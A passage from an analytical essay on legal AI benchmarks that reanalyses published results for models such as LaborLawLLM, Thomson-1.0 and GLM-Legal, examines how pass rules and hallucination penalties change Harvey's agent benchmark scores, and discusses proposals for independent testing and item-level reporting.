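A more recent specialised model shows that task-specific training can raise a model's average score without improving its performance on every task. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 51,236 examples to create LaborLawLLM and compared it with 25 other systems on 12 tasks in Chinese labour law. It came first with an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of DeepSeek-v3 and Hunyuan-turbo at 0.61.

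The table compares LaborLawLLM with the untuned model it came from and with whichever general model did best on each task. The tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | LaborLawLLM | Untuned Qwen2.5-7B | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a statute | 0.56 | 0.19 | **0.66** |
| Exam questions, one answer | **1.00** | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Exam questions, several answers | **0.95** | 0.48 | 0.86 |
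| Type of case | **0.99** | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Types of compensation | **0.96** | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Names of worker and employers | **0.98** | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Summarising the plaintiff's claims | 0.36 | 0.46 | **0.50** |
| Summarising the disputed issues | 0.57 | 0.64 | **0.70** |
| Finding the statute from a case's facts | **0.43** | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Finding the statute from a scenario | 0.11 | 0.22 | **0.36** |
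| Case analysis without statutes | 0.59 | 0.56 | **0.66** |
| Case analysis with statutes | 0.65 | 0.58 | **0.70** |

Lan and colleagues write in their abstract that LaborLawLLM significantly outperforms the other models "across all task categories", but their results contradict this. It trails the best general model on six of the twelve tasks and its own starting model on three. The first comparison is demanding because the best rival is chosen separately for each task, but LaborLawLLM also trails a single general model, DeepSeek-v3, on five.

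Its lead comes from the five tasks with short answers in a fixed format, including the exam questions and the names of the parties, where it averages 0.98 to DeepSeek-v3's 0.73. On the other seven tasks, DeepSeek-v3 leads by 0.52 to 0.47. The general model could have come first on a benchmark with more writing tasks and fewer classification tasks.

LaborLawLLM's training examples had the same format as the test, and answers in an unreadable format scored zero. The other models hadn't been trained on that format, so some of the gap on the short-answer tasks may reflect familiarity with the format rather than knowledge of labour law. The perfect score on exam questions is also worth checking, because the questions come from past public exams and the training data included exam-style questions. Close copies could have appeared in both.

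LaborLawLLM's answer format may have lowered its score on one task, finding the statute that applies to a scenario. The metric for that task rewards overlap with the wording of a reference answer, and the researchers found that their model tended to give a short citation. This wouldn't explain its weak summaries of claims and disputes, which another language model graded. The models it was compared with were also fairly old when the paper appeared in January 2026. They included GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model from March 2025.

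A labour tribunal would have good reason to try LaborLawLLM for sorting incoming cases by type, but the untuned model would probably do better at summarising each worker's claims.

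## Checking whether the verdict survives a change of suite

Anyone who builds a legal suite makes choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as whether to include a summarisation test or how many mistakes a memo can contain before it fails. If one model is clearly better than another at law, it should stay ahead under most of the alternatives. Readers who have the published scores can check this themselves with a spreadsheet:

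1. Leave out each test in turn and recalculate the average.
2. Change the weights and find the point at which the order reverses.
3. Replace the plain average with another measure, such as the number of tests won.
4. If a test has a pass mark, change the pass mark.
5. Repeat the comparison on a different suite, ideally one that somebody else built.

A claim that fails one of these checks may still be true, but it depends on the choice in question and should mention it.

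### Thomson against Claude Opus 4.8

Thomson Reuters made Thomson-1.0-Large by training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on legal, tax and news material. The company estimates that the final training run cost under $450,000 and the whole project about $40 million. On the ten legal benchmarks in *Thomson*, the model averages 78.4%, the highest of the ten models compared and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3%. *Thomson* describes the model only as competitive with the frontier.

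Adding up Thomson's leads over Opus 4.8 on the ten benchmarks gives a total of 1.1 points, or 0.11 per benchmark. If K is the number of benchmarks, L the average lead and dₖ the lead on benchmark k, then:

lead without benchmark k = (K × L − dₖ) / (K − 1)

The order therefore reverses whenever Thomson's lead on the missing benchmark is more than 1.1 points.

| Benchmark left out | Thomson's lead on it | Average lead over Opus 4.8 without it | First of the ten models |
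|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | +0.5 | +0.07 | Thomson |
| Information retrieval | +2.4 | **−0.14** | Opus 4.8 |
| Reasoning | −2.0 | +0.34 | Thomson |
| Classification | +0.4 | +0.08 | Thomson |
| Document processing | +0.8 | +0.03 | Thomson |
| Summarisation | +1.7 | **−0.07** | Opus 4.8 |
| Contract understanding | −3.4 | +0.50 | Thomson |
| Human queries | +3.8 | **−0.30** | Kimi K3 |
| Deep research | −1.9 | +0.33 | Thomson |
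| Harvey's agent benchmark | −1.2 | +0.26 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Leaving out a single benchmark can put any of four models first, depending on which benchmark is dropped. Kimi K3 ranks first without the human queries because its score on them was far below the others. A gap that large may come from a fault in the test run, so someone should read a few of the answers before counting it against the model.

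Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to identify because its column in the main table has no name. The column's LegalBench score of 84.3% and Harvey score of 55.5% match Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in a second table. The model has the highest reasoning and classification scores of the ten, and would rank first overall if not for its Harvey score.

The two tables also give different scores for Gemma4-31B on Harvey's benchmark, 34.2% in one and 30.2% in the other. The first figure is probably correct because it fits the model's published legal average.

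If we leave out two benchmarks at a time, Opus 4.8 beats Thomson in 18 of the 45 possible cases. A small change in the weights also puts Opus 4.8 ahead. It leads on both benchmarks that test agents, deep research and Harvey's, by an average of 1.55 points, while Thomson leads by an average of 0.53 points on the other eight. The agent benchmarks make up 20% of the average, and Opus 4.8 moves ahead once they make up slightly more than 25%. A firm that mainly wants an agent would give them much more weight than that.

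Other ways of aggregating the scores also favor Thomson. It beats Opus 4.8 on six benchmarks and loses on four, and it has a higher median (81.0% against 80.4%) and geometric mean. It also wins 75% of its comparisons with the other nine models, against 64% for Opus 4.8. So Thomson's lead isn't due to the use of the plain mean, though it does depend on which benchmarks are in the suite.

A lead of 0.11 points is also tiny compared with the likely error in the scores. For example, the legal deep research benchmark has only 53 questions, and other language models grade the answers. At most, these ten results suggest that Thomson and Opus 4.8 are about level.

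### What the ten rows hide

Most of the ten legal rows are averages. The reasoning row combines twelve tests, including the multiple-choice part of the bar exam and LEXam, a set of law school exam questions. The second table reports seven tests individually. On those seven, Opus 4.8 averages 72.5% and GPT-5.4 averages 69.8%, both ahead of Thomson's 69.6%.

Thomson scores 82.9% on the English LEXam questions, 11 points below Opus 4.8, and 90.8% on the bar exam questions, about 4 points below. Each test has more than 600 questions, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The two tests have little effect on the legal average in the main table, where they share a row with ten others, but each makes up a seventh of the total in the second table.

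The paper describes the seven tests as "independently developed public evaluations", but it also states that Thomson Reuters built two of them. ContractScrub tests whether a model can find drafting errors in a contract, and Query Sufficiency tests whether it notices that a legal question lacks a necessary fact. Excluding these two changes Opus 4.8's lead from 2.9 points to 3.1, so they make little difference to this comparison.

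Thomson Reuters also used a different method, a blind study in which experts compared answers from its system with answers from five systems built on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Across more than 3,000 rated conversations, the experts preferred the Thomson system to each of the others, most clearly on legal questions. But the Thomson system could search the company's licensed legal databases while the others could search only the web, so the study can't show which model is better. That may not matter to a customer who would buy the model and the databases together.

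### Thomson against the model it came from

Thomson's lead over Qwen3.5-397B is much more secure. Thomson is ahead on all ten legal benchmarks, by 1.6 to 15.1 points, so no weighting of the ten rows could reverse the order. Leaving out Harvey's benchmark, where the lead is largest, only reduces the average lead from 5.2 points to 4.1. At least one result within the rows goes the other way, with Thomson 0.6 points behind on LEXam, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

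The smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small, beats its starting model, Qwen3.6-35B, by 75.2% to 72.7% on the legal average. Its largest single gain, 7.6 points on human queries, is less than a third of the total gain across the benchmarks, so Thomson stays ahead if any one benchmark is left out. On LegalBench alone, however, the starting model leads by 80.3% to 79.9%.

That difference is small enough to be chance, so it isn't good evidence that training made the model worse. But someone who tested only on LegalBench would conclude that the training had achieved nothing. They would also choose Gemma4-31B, which has the highest LegalBench score of the five small models (83.1%) but by far the lowest score on Harvey's benchmark.

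### When "LegalBench" means part of LegalBench

Running all 162 LegalBench tasks takes time and money, and a researcher who runs only a few of them can still call the result a LegalBench score. Suppose again that the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. If the researcher picks tasks at random, the gap on the chosen tasks will usually fall within this distance of the gap on the whole suite:

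| Tasks chosen at random | 95% margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 points |
| 9 | 6 points |
| 15 | 5 points |

Even a random choice of tasks can leave out whole kinds of reasoning. Three tasks drawn at random have a 38% chance of all being interpretation tasks, because 118 of the 162 are. Fifteen tasks drawn at random have a 37% chance of including none on rhetoric, the type on which current models do worst.

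But researchers rarely have a reason to choose tasks at random. They may want tasks that suit their method, that a program can grade, or that earlier papers used. These are sensible reasons, but each makes the result a measure of those tasks and not of LegalBench. Trying many tasks and reporting only those on which the new method did best is much worse, and readers can't detect it unless the paper explains how the researchers chose the tasks.

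*Thomson* shows how much using a subset can change the result. Its contract row combines six tests, five of which come from LegalBench: the CUAD, MAUD and OPP-115 families, plus single tasks on app privacy policies and insurance claims. These five cover 83 of LegalBench's 162 tasks. The sixth test, ContractScrub, has a separately published score. If the row is a plain average of the six, we can use that score to calculate the average for the other five.

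| Model | LegalBench row | Average of the five LegalBench parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 79.2% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.8% | 73.9% |

Thomson is half a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on the LegalBench row, but on the five parts it is three points behind Opus 4.8 and level with Qwen3.5, the model it came from. Thomson's whole gain of 2.6 points over Qwen3.5 in contract understanding therefore seems to come from ContractScrub, where its score rose from 40.9% to 56.3%.

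The choice of tasks may not explain all of this. The contract row scores the CUAD and OPP-115 questions by macro-F1, and it gives the 138-item insurance task as much weight as all 38 CUAD tasks combined. But anyone who reports part of a suite has to make decisions like these, and here they are enough to remove a 3.5-point improvement.

The row also shows that the ten legal benchmarks overlap more than they appear to. The reasoning row reuses another 18 LegalBench tasks, so at least 101 of the 162 tasks appear outside the LegalBench row. Leaving out the LegalBench row therefore removes less of LegalBench than a reader would expect.

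### One benchmark, three pass rules

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark shows most clearly how a pass rule can change a score. According to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), each task begins with a request of about 50 words, written as if from a partner to a junior lawyer. Some of the client documents in the file are irrelevant, and the agent has to work out which. ClawdBytes' *Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that the file for the software company task contains eight important contracts among other papers, and that the 57 criteria cover nine legal issues the task's writers planted in the file. The answer either meets or fails each criterion, which might concern a fact, a dollar amount, a deadline, a citation or the format.

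There are at least three ways to turn these marks into a score:

- The criteria pass rate is the share of criteria that the answers meet.
- The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every criterion.
- The hallucination-gated all-pass rate also fails any task whose answer contains a false statement serious enough to mislead the reader.

The share of criteria met and the share of tasks with every criterion met can rank models differently. In a suite of ten tasks with 50 criteria each, a model A that missed one criterion on every task would meet 98% of the criteria but pass no tasks. A model B that missed ten criteria on each of five tasks and none on the other five would meet only 90% of the criteria but pass half of the tasks.

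The first published results, reported in May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), used the all-pass rule. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7.1% of a private set of tasks, Sonnet 4.6 5.4%, Opus 4.6 4.2%, GPT-5.5 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes and cost about $51 per task.

They also split the legal practice areas into three equal groups, found a different leading model in each, and concluded that firms should use several models. This may be good advice, but the evidence for it is thin. If the private set had 120 tasks, as it did in later tests, each group had about 40. A model with a 7.1% pass rate would complete about three of those, so one or two more passes could change which model leads.

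By November the best results were several times higher. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks Gemini 4 Argon first of 44 models with 27.08%, followed by Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open with 25.00% each. Two language models judge whether each answer passes, and the score is the average of their pass rates over the 120 tasks, so 27.08% means 65 passes in 240 judgements. The margin of error is about 8 points, too wide to separate the top five models.

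The same answers from Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria. If a task has 57 criteria and a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.963⁵⁷, or about 12%. The real figure is higher, partly because mistakes tend to occur together in the same tasks. Under the same assumption of independence, a model would have to meet about 98.8% of the criteria to pass half of such tasks, so small improvements near the top can raise the all-pass rate a lot.

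This also explains the scores in *Thomson*, where Opus 4.8 gets 86.9% on Harvey's benchmark and Thomson gets 85.7%. Both are almost certainly criteria pass rates. In Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey*, the open model GLM-5.1 met 85.3% of the criteria before training and 91.3% after. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* gives the trained model's all-pass rate as 12.6%. Thomson therefore almost certainly completes far fewer than 85.7% of its legal assignments.

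The pass rule could also decide Thomson's place in the overall legal average. Thomson leads Opus 4.8 by a total of 2.3 points across the nine other benchmarks. If the table used all-pass rates for Harvey's benchmark and Opus 4.8 completed three more of the 120 tasks than Thomson, Opus 4.8 would gain 2.5 points on that benchmark and come first overall.

### How errors in a rubric affect the score

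An all-pass rate is very sensitive to faults in the test. When Harvey revised the private tasks, it removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If each had been in a different task, no model could have passed more than 103 of the 120 tasks, or 86%. The same 17 faults would hardly affect the criteria pass rate, because with around 57 criteria per task, they would be only about one criterion in 400.

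While running the test, Vals AI also found that the judges could not see tracked changes in Word documents, although some criteria asked for them. It fixed this and changed how it calculates the criteria pass rate. A criterion used to count only if both judges passed it, but Vals AI now averages the two judges' pass rates, which gives higher figures for the same answers. Scores from before and after these revisions are not comparable. Harvey had launched the benchmark without a leaderboard partly because it expected the tasks to change.

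Vals AI also found that the pass rule affects which practice areas look easiest. Averaged over all the models, energy and natural resources had the highest all-pass rate, 30.5%, while intellectual property and corporate mergers had the highest criteria pass rates. Each practice area has only about five tasks, so one unusually easy task can raise an area's all-pass rate by up to 20 points.

### Adding a penalty for hallucinations

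Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* averages the verdicts of three judges and gives no credit for a task if the answer contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis used the plain all-pass rate when it started running Harvey's tasks in July. It added the hallucination check later because Harvey's studies with lawyers had found that false statements strongly affect which answers lawyers prefer.

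Apart from that check, the formula gives the same result as Vals AI's method, because the order of averaging over judges and tasks doesn't matter. Both testers use 120 private tasks from Harvey. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra ranks 12th at Vals AI and second at Artificial Analysis, behind a version of the same model made for legal work.

If hallucinations were spread randomly across the tasks, the share of tasks with none would be e^(−h), where h is the average number of hallucinations per task. Multiplying that share by the all-pass rate from Vals AI roughly predicts the score after the check.

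| Model | All-pass rate, Vals AI | Material hallucinations per task | Predicted score | Actual score, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 0.62 | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 0.89 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |

The prediction is close for the first three, so the hallucination check probably explains most of the reversal between OpenAI's and Meta's models. It doesn't explain Qwen 4 Max's result, which also met fewer criteria in this test (91.2% against 95.7%). The two testers use different judges and may use different model settings, so the close matches could be partly luck.

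Muse Spark 1.3 has the highest criteria pass rate among the top 15 models at Artificial Analysis, at 96.0%. It ranks tenth, with a score of 8.9%, because it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A firm whose lawyers check every sentence against the documents might still prefer it to a model that leaves more out.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, the share of answers that missed no more than one or two criteria. This is a useful check on any all-pass ranking. If the order of models changes when one missed criterion is allowed, the all-pass ranking probably depends on small details or on mistakes in the rubrics.

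### GLM-Legal

On 12 October 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-Legal, a specialised model based on its GLM-5.3-Flash. *智谱新模型，懂法方面全球第一了* (网易 [NetEase], 2026) claims that GLM-Legal leads the open-weight models (those anyone can download) on two of Vals AI's leaderboards, with 19.2% on Harvey's benchmark and 86.23% on LegalBench. The article's headline makes the broader claim that the model is first in the world at understanding law.

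Vals AI confirms the LegalBench score, which puts GLM-Legal 15th of 151 models. GLM-Legal scores 2.3 points above GLM-5.3-Flash and 2.3 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5. Whether it matches the frontier depends on which model it is compared with. It beats Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.7 points and is just ahead of GPT-5.4, but 14 models score higher, including several cheap ones from Google.

It ranks first among open-weight models, but only 0.02 points ahead of Kimi K3, which scored 86.21%. Vals AI's standard errors for other leading models on this test are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the two are effectively tied.

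GLM-Legal may not be an open-weight model. The day after its launch, Blanco (2026) wrote in *GLM-Legal Z.ai* that nobody had confirmed the weights were open, and that the trade publication Artificial Lawyer understood they were not, at least for the moment. Users had to apply for access.

The result on Harvey's benchmark is stronger evidence that the training worked. Blanco reports that GLM-Legal scored 19.2%, which is 12.5 points above its base model, so the base model scored 6.7%. On 120 tasks, that would be 23 passes against 8, a gap that chance would not easily explain. GLM-Legal's advantage over its base model therefore holds on two very different suites, unlike Thomson-1.0-Small's.

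The gain was much larger on Harvey's benchmark than on LegalBench, perhaps because of how Z.ai trained the model. According to Blanco, Z.ai trained it on tens of thousands of simulated legal assignments and used lawyers' criteria for judging the results as part of the training signal, which closely resembles Harvey's format. This training should also help with real assignments, but the 12.5-point gain may overstate the improvement on work that isn't marked against a list of criteria.

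We can't tell from GLM-Legal's score of 19.2% how it compares with frontier models. The leading score in May was only 7.1%, but it came from an older model. By November the leading score was 27.08%, on a revised test for which there is no GLM-Legal result. The revisions alone could have raised scores by several points, since the base model scored 10.42% on the revised test and Z.ai's figures imply 6.7% on the earlier version. Z.ai's three published demonstrations don't help either, because they compare GLM-Legal only with GLM-5.3-Flash.

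The best argument for GLM-Legal may be its price. Vals AI lists it at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A company that wants to classify millions of contract clauses could reasonably accept a score 2.3 points lower for less than a hundredth of the price, if it can get access. A company that wants to draft memos should wait until someone runs GLM-Legal and the current frontier models on the same version of Harvey's tasks.

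## Writing the report and judging someone else's

Readers can repeat the checks in the last section only if the researchers have published enough information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, sets a minimum for any AI evaluation, though a report on a large legal suite needs more detail. The minimum is to state the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

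| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Every task, with its source and number of test items | To spot families of tasks, and to see whether "LegalBench" means all 162 tasks or a selection |
| Prompts, model versions, settings and dates | To repeat the test, and to tell a better model from a better prompt |
| The floor and ceiling of each task | To know whether 78% is a good score |
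| Every task score, with its interval | To find the tasks on which the overall winner loses |
| Results by court, period or area of law | To judge the model on the reader's own kind of case |
| The averaging rule, and the result under at least one other | To see whether the ranking depends on the rule |
| The result for every item | To compare models question by question, apply new weights and find wrong labels |

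A change in test settings can shift a score as much as a change of model, so readers can mistake one for the other. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another.

Evaluators don't have to give every model the same prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to score all models by the same criteria but allows different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This guidance comes from nine countries and the European Union, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Evaluators who revise a prompt should record each change and its effect. In a comparison like Lawma's, that record would show how much help each side had.

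### A specimen entry

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point, and incomplete if it didn't address the question or lacked proper citations. Their paper has enough detail to fill in most of an entry for one product, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. The entry would normally be a row in a long table but is shown here as a column. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the published percentages.

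| Part of the entry | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer open legal research questions, with citations |
| Source and items | 202 questions: 162 hand-written or adapted, 20 from LegalBench's Rule QA, 20 from a bar exam course |
| System and dates | Thomson Reuters' product on 23–27 May 2024, apparently built on GPT-4 |
| Prompt | The question alone, pasted into a new chat |
| Floor | 0% accurate, for a tool that declines every question |
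| Ceiling | Unknown; graders agreed on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers from all the tools |
| Accurate | 42% (35% to 49%) |
| Incomplete | 25% (20% to 31%) |
| Hallucinated | 33% (27% to 40%) |
| Types of question | General research (80), law of a particular place or time (70), factual recall (30), false premises (22) |
| Averaging rule | Every question counts equally |
| Item results | Questions registered in advance; answers and labels promised on publication |

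A complete entry would also give a score and an interval for each type of question, and a second average that weights the four types equally. With 22 false-premise questions, the margin of error for that type could be as large as 21 points.

### 33% against 10%

Thomson Reuters, which makes the tool, replied to the study that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha and colleagues describe this as a 10% error rate, compare it with the study's 33%, and suggest that different test questions may explain the gap. They are not neutral, since two of them, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, also worked on the study.

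If 90% of answers are accurate, the other 10% includes every kind of failure, whereas the study's 33% leaves out incomplete answers. Including them raises the study's failure rate to 58%. The two sides therefore disagree by more than the usual comparison of 33% with 10% suggests, with 90% accuracy in one test and 42% in the other. Chance can't explain a gap this large, since the margin of error on the study's figure is about seven points.

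One explanation from Thomson Reuters is that the study included types of question it rarely or never sees from customers, which could account for part of the gap. The tool answered about 85 of the 202 questions accurately. If we drop all the factual recall and false-premise questions and assume the tool failed them all, its accuracy rises to 85 out of 150, or 57%. If we also drop the 40 questions from LegalBench and the bar exam course on the same assumption, it rises to 77%. The true effect is surely smaller, because Magesh and colleagues found that accuracy was highest on false-premise questions. To explain the rest of the gap, the remaining questions would have to be harder than the ones customers ask. This is possible, since many concern disagreements between courts or recent changes in the law.

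The grading probably differed too. In the study, an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement, and Westlaw's answers were long, averaging 350 words. Suppose an answer makes 20 checkable statements, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so a third of such answers would contain an error. A grader who checked only the main conclusion would pass many of them. Thomson Reuters had two lawyers grade each answer and a senior lawyer settle disagreements, but its reply doesn't include the grading standard, the questions, or the number of questions beyond "hundreds".

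Both results could be honest. A lawyer who checks every authority, as Thomson Reuters advises, might care most about whether the tool leads them toward the right answer, while one who plans to paste the answer into a brief needs the stricter standard. But only the study's figure comes with enough information for readers to judge whether it applies to them. Both figures describe a 2024 product, so they are weak evidence about what the company sells now.

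The researchers also had trouble getting access to the tool. They first tested a more limited product, Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that it had never meant that product for this kind of research. Ho told LawNext (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024) that the team had asked for the right product three times without success. The company provided access around the time the first results came out.

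### Six choices

Guha and colleagues use the dispute to illustrate that whoever builds a benchmark makes six choices and can bias the result with any of them.

| Choice | What the builder decides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which work to test | A test of summaries alone hides failures at checking whether a case is still good law |
| Construction | Which documents or questions to use | Easy examples make every product look reliable |
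| Protocol | Prompts, settings and number of runs | Google's unusual prompting put Gemini ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU; under standard conditions GPT-4 led |
| Measurements | What to score, and for which groups | A chest X-ray model scored 0.87 overall but 0.77 on the untreated patients who most needed a diagnosis |
| Systems | Which products and versions to include | Meta entered a different version of its model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, from the one it released |
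| Transparency | What to publish | Developers can train on published questions, and nobody can check hidden ones |

In the X-ray example, 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is perfect.

### Why buyers know so little

Guha and colleagues call a market "legible" if the public can find out how well its common products perform, and they argue that the legal AI market isn't. Sellers rarely publish how often their tools make things up or decline to answer, or how these rates vary by area of law. Without this information, it is hard for lawyers to meet their professional duty to understand the technology they rely on. Courts and bars lack it too, and Guha and colleagues think this may be why so many courts require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, whatever the tool and however they used it.

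Part of their case is out of date. The paper, accepted in October 2025 and published in July 2026, states that no public benchmark covers legal research questions or the drafting of briefs. Legal Research Bench and Harvey's benchmark have since filled much of that gap. However, their published rankings mostly compare models, while lawyers buy products that add databases, search and instructions to a model. Harvey also sells such products, so it has a stake in the tests it writes.

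Each group that could do the testing has a weakness. Sellers have money and expertise, but they also have an interest in the result. They can choose narrow tasks and report averages that hide a weak area. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but a firm that finds the best one gains an advantage by not telling others. Academics have less at stake financially, but they often lack money and access, and journals reward creating a new benchmark more than rerunning an old one. Public bodies have a reason to test the whole market but usually lack the technical staff.

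### Three ways to organise the testing

Guha and colleagues therefore propose three arrangements for different budgets. They give no dollar figures, but each arrangement assumes about a tenth of the resources of the previous one.

The most expensive option is an independent institution that chooses the tasks, tests the products itself and publishes results regularly, perhaps every year. The proposal follows the example of the US standards agency NIST, which has tested facial recognition since 1994. NIST uses private data, and buyers can see how each system does on particular groups of people.

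With about a tenth of the money, an institution could coordinate a consortium. Public bodies would lead in choosing the tasks, academics would set the procedures, and law firms would supply funding and lawyers to write questions and grade answers. MLPerf, which academics and large technology companies set up in 2018 to measure computing speed, worked in a similar way. But firms might pay only for tests of their own kind of work, and might want to see the results before everyone else so that competitors who paid nothing don't benefit equally. Thomson Reuters also proposed a consortium in its reply to the hallucination study.

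The cheapest option, at about a hundredth of the cost of the first, is a grant for one narrow test. Guha and colleagues would use it to test tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, such as chatbots that answer questions about eviction or bankruptcy. Unlike law firms, which can run some tests of their own, tenants can't test these tools themselves.

Under the first arrangement, a company that expects a poor result can stay away, because NIST evaluates only the systems that their owners submit. A new institution could buy the products and test them without asking the sellers, as long as their terms allowed it. Law firms could also refuse to buy a product that hasn't taken part, which might work better than appealing to the seller's sense of duty.

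NIST launched a broader programme in 2026, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on data they haven't seen. Its first three tasks are about images, so it doesn't yet help anyone buying legal software.

### The cost of grading and the law's variety

Cost is probably the most serious of several objections to public benchmarking. Magesh and colleagues graded 202 answers from each of four systems by hand, 808 in all. If each took 15 minutes, that would be about 200 hours of expert time, and every further product would add about 50. Language models can now do much of the grading, as they do for Harvey's benchmark, which would reduce the cost. Some expert time would still be needed, because the International Network advises checking the models' grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Testing only the most popular products would reduce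 the cost further, but smaller companies would then have no way to show that their products are better.

Another objection is that the law varies too much. The right answer to a question about eviction may depend on the county and change from year to year, so a national benchmark would need a great many questions. Guha and colleagues accept this as one reason legal benchmarking is hard. A test limited to a few places would still be useful in those places, as long as nobody presented it as a test of eviction law in general.

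Evaluators can't always publish the questions in a legal test, because lawyers must keep clients' documents confidential and much American case law sits in private databases, even though the law itself is public. They can still describe how they built the test, publish its categories and scores, and write artificial examples that show what the questions look like, although readers would have to trust that the labels are correct. ISED recommends much the same for safety tests that are too dangerous to publish.

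### Public, private and partly released tests

Test builders can publish some items and keep the rest secret.

| | Public | Private | Partly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LegalBench | Vals AI's CaseLaw v2 | Harvey's benchmark |
| Who can check the labels? | Anyone | The owner | Anyone, for the released part |
| Who can test a new model? | Anyone | The owner | Anyone, for the released part |
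| Can developers train on the items? | Yes | Only if the items leak | Yes, for the released part |

ISED favours releasing some of the items and keeping the rest hidden as a control. If a model does much better on the public items than on the hidden ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. For this to work, the builders must choose the hidden items at random, or one set may be harder than the other. They should also hide whole contracts or opinions rather than single questions, as in CaselawQA's split.

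The hidden part has to be fairly large. Suppose a model gets 85% of 500 public items right and 80% of 500 hidden ones. The five-point gap has a margin of error of 4.7 points, just small enough to suggest a problem. With only 100 hidden items, the margin would be 8.4 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

A developer can also use the published items to write thousands of similar ones for training. The model's scores on both parts would then rise together, so the control wouldn't reveal this training. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the test reduces the risk substantially. Even a fully private test isn't completely safe, because evaluators send the developer the questions when they run a model on its servers.

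Staged release suits law because courts keep issuing new decisions, so the builders of a test could write new questions each year and publish the previous year's. Outsiders could then check the old labels, though only after people had relied on the scores.

### Sharing results item by item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues, as Burnell and colleagues did in *Science* in 2023, that testers should routinely publish their results item by item. It introduces OpenEval, a collection meant to show that this can be done. OpenEval holds more than 10 million responses from 444 models to about 160,000 items. Each record includes the original question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings and response, and the score.

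Per-item results can help find faulty items. For each item, researchers calculate the correlation between the models' results on it and their scores on the rest of the test. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, so strong models got it right far more often than weak ones. Others had correlations near zero or negative. On a legal test, items that the best models miss and the worst get right may well have the wrong label, so a lawyer could reread those first.

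Item-level data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. In a well-known test of simple deduction about which animals fear which, the questions fell into groups by correct answer (sheep, wolf, or mouse and cat), so models' success depended partly on which animal they tended to name. The same analysis could show whether scores on yes-or-no contract tasks depend on how readily a model answers yes.

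*Every Eval Ever* addresses the related problem of testers recording results in incompatible ways. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats in results covering about 22,000 models and 2,300 benchmarks. Their shared format records who ran the test, whether they also made the model, how they ran it, the settings, and what each score means. A second file can hold the result for every item. Because that file and many of the fields are optional, the project can include old results, but a valid record can omit what a careful reader most needs.

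The main worry about publishing item-level data is again that developers will train on it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that testers can hold items back, delay publication or give access only to verified researchers. It also points out that publishing responses doesn't require rerunning the models, although somebody has to convert, check and store the files.

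### What official bodies ask for

Government guidance is also moving towards more detailed reporting, but much of it is general and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to make claims beyond what they tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further, telling evaluators to identify the parts of the ability they are testing and measure them separately. In law, that would at least mean separate scores for contracts and court opinions.

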